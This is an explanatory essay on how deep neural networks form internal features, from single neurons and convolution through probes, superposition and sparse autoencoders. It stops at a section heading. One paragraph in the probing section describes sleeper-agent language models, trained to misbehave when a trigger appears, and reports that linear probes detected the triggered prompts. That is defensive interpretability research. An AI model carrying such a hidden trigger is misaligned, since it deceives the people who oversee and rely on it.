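# How deep neural networks build features layer by layer, and why unwanted features appear

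## Neurons, layers and learning from error

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, but an automatic procedure called training sets the millions of numbers that govern the arithmetic, repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples. Such networks recognise faces, transcribe speech, translate and write. During training, they develop internal detectors for properties of their inputs.

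The same kind of training produces both detectors that a designer would hope for and detectors that nobody wanted. A network that learns to tell photographs of faces from other photographs may develop units that respond to edges, eyes or a whole face. A model that learns to rank job applicants from a firm's past decisions may develop a detector that responds to an applicant's likely gender, based on their first name.

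In LibreTexts' *Toward deep learning*, Michael Nielsen imagines building a face-detection network by hand. He divides the task into questions, such as whether there is an eye in the top left of the image or a nose in the middle. He then divides these into smaller questions, such as whether there is an eyebrow or an iris, until each concerns only a few pixels and a single unit can compute the answer. Nielsen offers this as an aid to intuition and adds that choosing all the numbers by hand would be impractical, so a learning procedure has to find them. Finding out whether that procedure produces such a tidy structure requires examining trained networks.

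### One neuron, worked by hand

The basic component is the neuron, or unit. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In the notation of Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, slightly simplified:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and F is the function. The result, h, is the neuron's activation. An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. The bias works as a threshold with the sign reversed, so the more negative it is, the more excitation the neuron needs before it responds.

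Most networks of the past decade or so have used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), or a close variant, for F. ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Older networks used smooth S-shaped curves, but networks with many layers typically learn much faster with ReLU, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review of the field.

Nine weights are enough to make an edge detector. Take a grey image in which 0 stands for a dark pixel and 1 for a bright one, and a neuron that covers a patch three pixels wide and three high. Its weights form three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), and its bias is zero. Now place it on a patch whose left and middle columns are dark and whose right column is bright. Every row of the patch reads (0, 0, 1), so every row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the three rows together make 3. On other patches the same weights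 give other totals:

| Patch | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Columns dark, dark, bright | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform, all dark or all bright | 0 | 0 |
| Columns bright, dark, dark (the mirrored edge) | −3 | 0 |
| Rows dark, dark, bright (a horizontal edge) | 0 | 0 |

So the neuron responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right, and to none of the other three. A bias of −2 would narrow the response further. The full-contrast edge would still give 3 − 2 = 1, but a faint edge, from 0 to 0.5, would give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. Different patches can also produce the same activation. With the original bias, columns of dark, bright, bright also give 3, because the middle column has a weight of zero.

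### Layers, convolution and pooling

A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the outputs of the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with two or more of them is considered deep. The simplest kind of layer is fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. This is wasteful for images, because an edge looks the same wherever it appears, but the network would have to learn a separate detector for each location.

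A convolutional layer avoids this waste by applying one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. The resulting activations form a grid, called a feature map, that records where the filter's pattern occurs. (Mathematicians would call this operation cross-correlation, but the difference from convolution has no practical effect because training sets the weights.) Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, calculate the reduction in learned numbers for a colour image of 32×32 pixels with three values per pixel. Ten 5×5 filters need 760 learned numbers and produce 10,240 activations. A fully connected layer with as many outputs would need a weight for each of the 3,072 input values in each of its 10,240 neurons, or more than 31 million weights.

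A filter in the second layer also covers a small patch, but it reads that patch from every first-layer feature map instead of from the pixels. A second-layer neuron can therefore combine the activations of every kind of first-layer detector in that patch into a single weighted sum.

Designers insert pooling layers between some of the convolutional layers to shrink the grid. The usual form, max-pooling, divides a feature map into 2×2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each, so a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6. Max-pooling has no weights to learn. It discards the exact position of the strongest response within each block, so a pattern that shifts by a pixel will often produce the same output.

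A neuron's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, also grows with depth. With 3×3 filters, a first-layer neuron depends on a square 3 pixels across. A second-layer neuron depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer neurons. Their squares are each shifted by one pixel from the next, so together they span 5 pixels. A third layer brings the span to 7. In general, L layers of filters K pixels wide give a receptive field 1 + L × (K − 1) pixels across.

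Each 3×3 layer widens the region a neuron covers by two pixels, so a neuron would need 112 layers below it to cover an image 224 pixels wide. Pooling reduces the number of layers needed. After one 2×2 pooling, neighbouring grid positions are two image pixels apart, so every later 3×3 layer adds four pixels instead of two.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, compared stacks of small filters with single large ones. If each layer has C feature maps, three stacked 3×3 layers use 27C² weights, while a single 7×7 layer with the same receptive field uses 49C², or 81% more. The stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once. When they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer, the shallower network's error rate on its first guess was 7% higher.

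The formula gives the maximum size of a neuron's receptive field, but the pixels that matter in practice cover a smaller area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. In some networks, the effective field starts small and grows during training. A neuron whose receptive field is large enough to cover a whole face may thus depend mostly on the middle of that field.

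### Why the nonlinear step is necessary

Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between layers, a deep network could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Suppose one layer computes y = 2x + 1 and the next computes z = 3y − 4. Substituting the first into the second gives z = 6x − 1, which a single layer could have computed. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows that the same holds for layers of any width by multiplying the two sets of weights into one equivalent set. Repeating this step would reduce a hundred such layers to one.

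A second first-layer neuron could have the edge detector's weights mirrored, in rows of (1, 0, −1), and a neuron in the next layer could add the two activations. Without ReLU, they always cancel, because each is the negative of the other, such as 3 and −3. With ReLU, the negative activation becomes 0, so the sum is 3 whether the edge is bright on the right (3 + 0) or on the left (0 + 3), and the upper neuron responds to both kinds of vertical edge.

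A single neuron applied to the pixels can't do that. If it outputs zero on all-dark and all-bright patches, its totals for an edge and its photographic negative must add up to zero or less, so they can't both be positive.

### Learning from error

Training starts from small random weights, and the first outputs are worthless. To improve them, the procedure needs a measure of how wrong they are. This is the loss, a single number that is small when the outputs are close to the correct answers. The simplest version takes the residual error, the correct answer minus the network's prediction, squares it, halves it and adds up the results over the examples. (Networks that choose among categories usually have a loss based on the probability they gave to the right one, but there too the gap between the target and the prediction drives the correction.)

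For each weight, one can then ask how much the loss would rise if that weight rose by a tiny amount. The list of all the answers is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, give the rule in its plainest form:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here E is the loss, ∂E/∂w is the gradient entry for the weight w, and ε is a small positive number that sets the step size. Suppose an output neuron has a single input with the value 2 and a weight of 0.1, so it outputs 0.2. The correct answer is 1, so the residual error is 0.8. With the squared loss, the gradient entry is minus the residual error times the input, or −1.6. A step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.16, to 0.26. The output is now 0.52, and the residual error has shrunk to 0.48.

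Real networks do this for millions of weights at once. LeCun and colleagues compare the loss to a hilly landscape in which each adjustment to the weights is a step downhill. In practice, the procedure estimates the slope from a few examples, adjusts the weights, and repeats with the next few. After training, engineers test the network on examples it was not trained on.

In the example above, the weight fed straight into the output, where the correct answer was available. A weight ten layers down feeds a neuron for which no correct answer is given. Backpropagation, described by Rumelhart and colleagues, computes the gradient entries for such weights in two passes. The forward pass computes every activation from the input up to the output. The backward pass starts with the error at the output and works down. For each neuron, it adds up the effect that a small change in that neuron's activation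 would have on the loss through all the neurons above it. The gradient entry for a weight is then the error signal at the neuron that receives the connection, multiplied by the activation of the neuron that sends it. If the sending neuron has zero activation on an example, that example does not change the weight.

This procedure can produce an edge filter without anyone specifying its weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* applies a two-pixel edge filter, (1, −1), to a small black-and-white image and records the output. It then trains a second filter, which starts with random weights, to reproduce that output. After ten steps, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. This case is easy because the training data includes the exact output the filter should produce, which is not given for hidden neurons in a deep network.

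### Text and the transformer

Text has to be converted to numbers before a network can process it. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own list of numbers, called its embedding, which the network looks up whenever the token occurs. Embeddings are weights like any others. They start out random, so nothing in the numbers for "Maria" initially marks it as a name. Gradient descent then adjusts them during training, and words that occur in similar settings end up with similar embeddings. LeCun and colleagues give Tuesday and Wednesday as one example, and Sweden and Norway as another.

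Most language models today are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin's *Transformers* (2025) describes as the standard architecture for building them. A transformer keeps a running representation for each token, a list of numbers that begins as the token's embedding (usually with some information about its position). Each layer adds its output to this representation, whereas in a plain convolutional network each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. LUMS's *How a Transformer Computes the Next Token* (2026) outlines how the sum accumulates from the first layer to the last. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream, a name unrelated to residual error. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

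Each layer makes two additions to the running representation. The first comes from attention, which computes for each token a weighted average of information across tokens, with weights that depend on the content of the text. In a model that works from left to right, the average includes only the token itself and those before it. The second comes from a feedforward block, which is made of ordinary neurons and handles one token at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, so something computed at an applicant's first name must pass through it to reach the end of the application, where a model produces its verdict. After the last layer, the network converts the running representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

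The division between convolutional networks for images and transformers for text is no longer strict. Li and colleagues date the takeover of computer vision by transformers to 2021. It is still easier to see how layers work in convolutional networks, because each neuron depends on a specific patch of the image.

### Where the correct answers come from

Computing the loss requires correct answers, and there are two main ways to get them. In supervised learning, people label each example. Simonyan and Zisserman trained their networks on 1.3 million images, each assigned to one of 1,000 categories. Alternatively, the network can learn to predict part of the data itself. A language model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the token that actually follows is the correct answer. This requires no labels, so almost any text can be used for training.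 The designers also don't list which things are worth distinguishing, as they do when they choose 1,000 categories.

With either method, the loss depends on the hidden neurons only through the output. Designers choose the number of layers, the size of the filters, the loss and the data, but no one specifies what any hidden neuron should detect. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that the desired states of the hidden units are "not specified by the task", and that the learning procedure has to determine what they represent.

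In one demonstration, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt …" about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Each person had a separate input unit that was on only for that person, so the input held no information about nationality, age or descent. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network completed the other four correctly. When the researchers examined the weights from the names to the first six hidden units, they found that one unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

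## What a feature is and how one is identified

Rumelhart and colleagues worked out what the hidden units of their family-tree network encoded by examining the weights from 24 names to six units. In a network with millions of weights, researchers need a definition of a feature and tests that could prove a guess wrong.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that gives one number for every input. A neuron's activation is such a number, and so is a weighted sum of the activations of several neurons in a layer. Researchers call this weighted sum a direction, because its weights define an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

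This definition is too broad on its own, because the sum of a cat detector and a car detector also qualifies. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered two ways to narrow it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts only properties that people understand, but this could exclude something chemically important that a protein-structure network detects and nobody has noticed yet. The second counts any property to which a sufficiently large network reliably devotes a neuron. They preferred the second, though they admitted it is slightly circular.

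*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour related to it. But a network can represent a property without using it, so it helps to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents through a neuron or a direction, and to ask separately whether the network uses it. Researchers have not settled whether every feature has a direction. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that many do, along with counterexamples, and treat the claim that all do as a useful approximation.

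In a convolutional network, single neurons are a natural place to start looking for features, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A transformer's residual stream has no operation that acts on each of its numbers separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could mix these numbers together, adjust the surrounding weights to undo the mixing, and get exactly the same outputs. So there is no reason to expect a property to correspond to any single number in the stream.

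### Readable, selective and used

The statement that a hiring model "has a gender feature" could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. Gender may be readable, so that someone with access to the activations could work out an applicant's gender. A unit may be selective, responding to gender and little else. Or the model may use gender, so that its output would change if the part of the activations that represents gender changed.

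| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe predicts the property on new inputs | Whether the output depends on it |
| Selective | The unit responds to varied examples of the property and not to similar alternatives | Whether untested inputs also excite it, and whether later layers use it |
| Used | The output changes when researchers change the activation | What the unit computes |

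The standard tool for testing readability is the linear probe. A researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records one layer's activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The classifier is a weighted sum plus a constant, so training it searches for a direction in activation space. If the classifier predicts the labels well on new inputs, the layer holds the information in a form that a single neuron in the next layer could use.

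A successful probe doesn't show that any later neuron uses the feature it detects. Imagine a hiring model with two hidden neurons, one that tracks an applicant's experience and one that tracks gender, and a final score of 1 × experience + 0 × gender. A probe would recover gender perfectly, but changing the gender neuron wouldn't change the score. Real networks also carry unused information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require.

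A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, or because it is powerful enough to fit arbitrary patterns. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a control for the second problem. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe's success is weak evidence about what the network represents.

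Another control is to probe an untrained network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to a small network for classifying images of handwritten digits and found that its layers were already useful to the probes before training. Random weights scramble the input, but they don't necessarily destroy the information in it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in a network that generates molecules. For every property tested, probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes detected almost none of the change.

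Units can respond selectively to one kind of object even in an untrained network. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave random weights to AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and showed it faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of non-face object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 out of 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the non-face objects. About 22 would be expected to do so by chance at the threshold they used. The units also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, and they still responded more to faces when tested with four new sets of face images.

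Finding a few hundred face-selective units in a trained network does not by itself show that training produced them. To show that, the result has to exceed what the same search finds in an untrained copy of the network.

To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, removes whatever a probe was reading. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, the edited activations are:

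h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

Here h·w is the weighted sum that the probe computes, and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. With activations (3, 1) and direction (1, 1), the probe reads 4. The formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1), leaving (1, −1), for which the probe reads 0. The researcher then checks whether the network's output has changed. Activation patching instead copies the relevant part of the activations from one input to another, such as from an application with a woman's name to one with a man's, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly.

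These results also need careful interpretation. If the output stays the same after an edit, the network may also hold the information elsewhere. If the output changes, the edit may have damaged other properties that share the direction. Hu and colleagues add that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing component, so the measured effect combines the component's contribution with the response of the rest of the network. They also cite work in which a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance for the task, although other researchers have changed the output by manipulating interpretable units.

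For some purposes, it is enough that a feature can be read from the network. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can use this signal even if we don't know how the model uses it. The same is true of an audit that only checks whether a network encodes a sensitive attribute, for example by probing a face-recognition network for gender.

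### Seven tests of a curve detector

The most thoroughly argued example of a selective unit is the curve detector. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In an early layer called mixed3b, they found a family of neurons that seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to its own orientation. Many researchers doubted that such neurons detect what they appear to, since a neuron that responds to a texture common on dogs is easy to mistake for a dog detector. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments, each ruling out a different mistake.

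1. Feature visualization. They adjusted the pixels of an image to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible, and the result was reliably a curve. This rules out the possibility that the neuron responds only to something that accompanies curves in photographs, because the procedure adds only what excites the neuron.
2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that excited a neuron most contained curves at the expected orientation, and those that excited it moderately contained flawed or slightly rotated ones. This rules out an artificial image that is unlike anything the neuron responds to in practice. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain, optimisation usually gives one extreme example, while a dataset shows the whole range.
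3. Synthetic examples. They drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons responded only near the expected orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. This rules out a detector for lines or corners, and also one for some object with curved edges, such as a clock.
4. Joint tuning. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. This rules out a collection of unrelated detectors that happen to like curved things.
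5. Implementation. They read the weights that feed the neurons and found an arrangement that computes curves from simpler lines and curves. This makes a hidden second cause of strong responses unlikely, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.
6. Use by later neurons. The neurons in the next layer that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. This rules out an idle by-product that nothing else in the network reads.
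7. Reconstruction by hand. They set the weights of a new network themselves, following their account of the algorithm. This rules out an explanation that sounds right but is too vague to work. Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found that the handmade neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some rare stimulus other than a curve might still excite the neurons. The tests also differ in strength. Hu and colleagues warn that feature visualizations can show compelling structure that has little to do with the network's computation, which is a reason not to rely on that test alone. None of the seven tests removes the curve detectors and measures the effect on the network's final answers. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the neurons respond selectively to curves, but they show only that the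 next layer uses the neurons' output.

The same tests apply to unexpected features. For example, InceptionV1 has high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. They appear to help find the edges of objects, since backgrounds are often out of focus.

### A neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs

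Neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs, and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle visual quality they share, such as a rounded outline. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

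This neuron's activation is a feature in the sense that it is a scalar function of the input, but it does not correspond to any single property that a person would name. The neuron is not selective for cat faces, because it may respond just as strongly to a car. The network could still represent cat faces cleanly, as a direction that combines this neuron with others that respond to cat faces but not to cars. This case is therefore a problem for the idea that each neuron stands for one feature, but the definition of a feature still works if it allows directions.

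A neuron that responds to several kinds of image is not necessarily polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which are two orientations of the same object. Deciding whether a neuron responds to one feature or several takes some judgement, and searching a dataset for images that activate it may not be enough.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are common enough to be a problem for interpretation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described one that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. These neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of features.

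Olah and colleagues also found a clue to how these neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cars and little else. The next layer has no equivalent neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This can work as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, because the pattern across the neurons still shows which of the two is present. Since the network had already computed a clean car signal, the mixing can't be a failure to tell cars from dogs.

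### Superposition

The proposed explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features and two numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the numbers can be negative, as they can in a residual stream, and place the directions for features A, B and C at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

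The network stores a set of active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and applying ReLU. If only B is active, the stored pair is (−0.5, 0.87), and the reading for A before ReLU is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This false signal is called interference. ReLU changes it to 0, the correct value.

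| Active features | Stored pair | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, then 0 | 1 | −0.5, then 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, then 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the readings are perfect. With two, each active feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. If each feature is independently active one time in a hundred, then when A is active, at least one of the other two is also active only about 2% of the time. If each is active half the time, this happens 75% of the time.

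Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them using ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

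In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature gives its neighbour a reading of about 0.31. This reading is positive, so ReLU does not remove it. A bias of −0.31 would remove it but would also reduce the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off for sparse features in general, where a nonlinear step suppresses small interference but also shrinks the true values.

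A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A wide layer could therefore hold many times more features than neurons, with only slight interference between most pairs.

It is less certain how far real networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear which results from their toy models carry over, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also form in networks that have enough neurons for every feature, so finding them does not prove superposition. The car feature in InceptionV1 is stronger evidence, because the researchers could trace a clean feature into the neurons that share it.

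### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. Since about 2023, the main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first.

The researcher starts by running the original network on a large number of inputs and recording the activations at one layer. The autoencoder's encoder turns each list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, often 8 to 32 times as long. Each number in z is the activation of one autoencoder unit, and each unit has its own learned direction. The decoder multiplies every unit's activation by its direction and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. In the standard version, training lowers this loss:

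|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The left-hand part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand part penalises activity, so most of the z's end up at zero for any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the triangle example, an autoencoder with three units could learn the directions A, B and C and describe the pair (−0.5, 0.87) as "B = 1". Finally, the researcher labels each unit based on the inputs that activate it, usually with a language model writing the labels because a single autoencoder may have millions of units.

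In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the first five layers that Olah and colleagues had studied. Some curve orientations had no neuron that responded to them, but the autoencoder found curve features for several of these orientations. Gorton checked the features with synthetic curves, the third of the tests above. The network had represented those orientations through combinations of neurons, so a search of single neurons had missed them.

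The autoencoder also separated some mixed neurons. It split one neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a flaw in the autoencoder and trained two more with heavier penalties on activity. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger, which is consistent with that suspicion. The autoencoder split another neuron, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

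Gorton presents these as selected examples from an early study and does not systematically measure how often the method succeeds. The autoencoders for two of the layers each covered only one group of neurons. Later experiments showed that many features spread across groups, so those autoencoders would have missed the parts of those features outside their group.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

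Training these autoencoders twice on the same network can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. With about 131,000 units each, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. If they had found the network's true list of features, as researchers had hoped, the lists should have matched. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the output is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" but not a complete list of what the model uses.

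The disagreement may matter less than that figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. Groups of unstable features tended to cover the same small region of the activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently. A feature that recurs, or a whole region, is therefore more reliable than a single feature from a single run.

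Another problem is that the size of the autoencoder affects what counts as one feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Bussmann (2025) moved units from large autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these units improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had missed something. But when the researchers trained another autoencoder on a large one's directions, many of those directions broke down into combinations of simpler ones, so even a large autoencoder does not necessarily contain basic parts.

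The penalty on activity explains some of this. In the triangle example, A and B together produce the pair (0.5, 0.87), which is also an arrow of length 1. An autoencoder that describes it as "A = 1 and B = 1" incurs a penalty of 2, while one with a dedicated unit for the combination incurs a penalty of 1. If A and B often occur together, training therefore favours the combined unit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "red triangle" in place of separate units for "red" and "triangle". A specific unit can also replace a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a unit for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a separate unit for that word carries the information instead. Someone relying on the general unit would wrongly conclude that "short" doesn't start with S.

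In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. In a simpler version where all features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them.

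They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the parts at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their units were and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. As with probes on untrained networks, good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The result does not rule out that the method finds something real, because the restricted autoencoders could still learn through their remaining parts.

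Labels are another source of error, because they are usually based only on the inputs that activate a unit. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 and found a coffee feature that also responded to coffins. They had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. When they amplified features to influence the model's text, the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

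A unit labelled "female first names" would therefore need to be tested as carefully as the curve detectors were, using names from many languages, ambiguous names, and words that only resemble names. To show that the model uses the unit, Barez and colleagues would also check whether removing the unit's activity removes the related behaviour, whether activating the unit alone produces that behaviour, and whether other behaviour stays the same.

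## How one layer builds on the one below

A neuron in an upper layer does the same arithmetic as an edge detector, except that its inputs are the activations of other detectors instead of pixels. Someone who knows what those detectors respond to can tell from each weight whether a lower feature counts as evidence for or against the new feature.

### AND, OR and NOT

Consider a face unit with three inputs: a left-eye detector, a right-eye detector and a mouth detector. Each outputs 1 if its part is present and 0 if it is absent, and each has a weight of 1. What the unit computes then depends on its bias:

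| Parts present | Output with bias −2 | Output with bias −1 | Output with bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a bias of −2, the unit responds only when all three parts are present, which makes it an AND. With a bias of 0, it responds to any part, which makes it an OR, though its output also increases with the number of parts present. With a bias of −1, it responds when at least two of the three are present. That might be the most useful setting for photographs, where a hand or a lock of hair often covers one eye.

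A negative weight acts as NOT. Suppose the AND unit gets a fourth input, from a beak detector, with a weight of −1. A human face still gives 3 − 2 = 1, but two eyes, a mouth and a beak give 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. Some neurons in InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier with the curve detectors, rely almost entirely on NOT. They respond to black-and-white regions, and nearly all their large weights are negative ones from colour detectors, so any colour suppresses them.

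No single neuron can compute exclusive or (XOR), which means responding only when exactly one of two features is present. The neuron's bias b must be zero or less, or it would respond when neither feature is present. For it to respond to each feature alone, its weights w₁ and w₂ must make both w₁ + b and w₂ + b positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is also positive. When both features are present, the total is w₁ + w₂ + b, which is at least as large because b is zero or less, so the neuron responds when it shouldn't. Two layers can compute XOR if one neuron computes ReLU(A − B), another computes ReLU(B − A), and a neuron in the next layer adds the results. Olah and colleagues report finding circuits in InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR and XOR over high-level visual features.

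The logical names are approximations, because real activations are not limited to 0 and 1. If a very clear left eye produced an activation of 3, the AND unit would output 3 − 2 = 1 from that eye alone, the same as for a complete face.

### Why position matters

So far the face unit ignores where the parts are. In a convolutional layer, each input is a feature map, and a unit has a separate weight for every position in its patch. Suppose the patch is a three-by-three grid, with one map for eyes and another for mouths. A unit sensitive to arrangement could have a weight of 1 for an eye at the top left, 1 for an eye at the top right, 1 for a mouth at the bottom centre, and 0 everywhere else. A unit that ignores arrangement could have a weight of 1 at all nine positions in both maps. Both units have a bias of −2.

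| Picture | Sensitive to arrangement | Ignores arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Scrambled face, with the mouth at the top and the eyes in the bottom corners | 0 − 2, then 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Eyes in both top corners and at the bottom centre, no mouth | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The second unit would accept a scrambled face, and even a face with three eyes and no mouth. On ordinary photographs, though, the two units give identical outputs, so the loss would hardly distinguish between them during training. Finding out which kind of unit a network has requires either unusual test images or a look at the weights. (Whether whole networks rely on the arrangement of parts is a harder question, because a network has many routes to its answer.)

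Sensitivity to arrangement doesn't tie the unit to one place in the image, because convolution still applies it at every position.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

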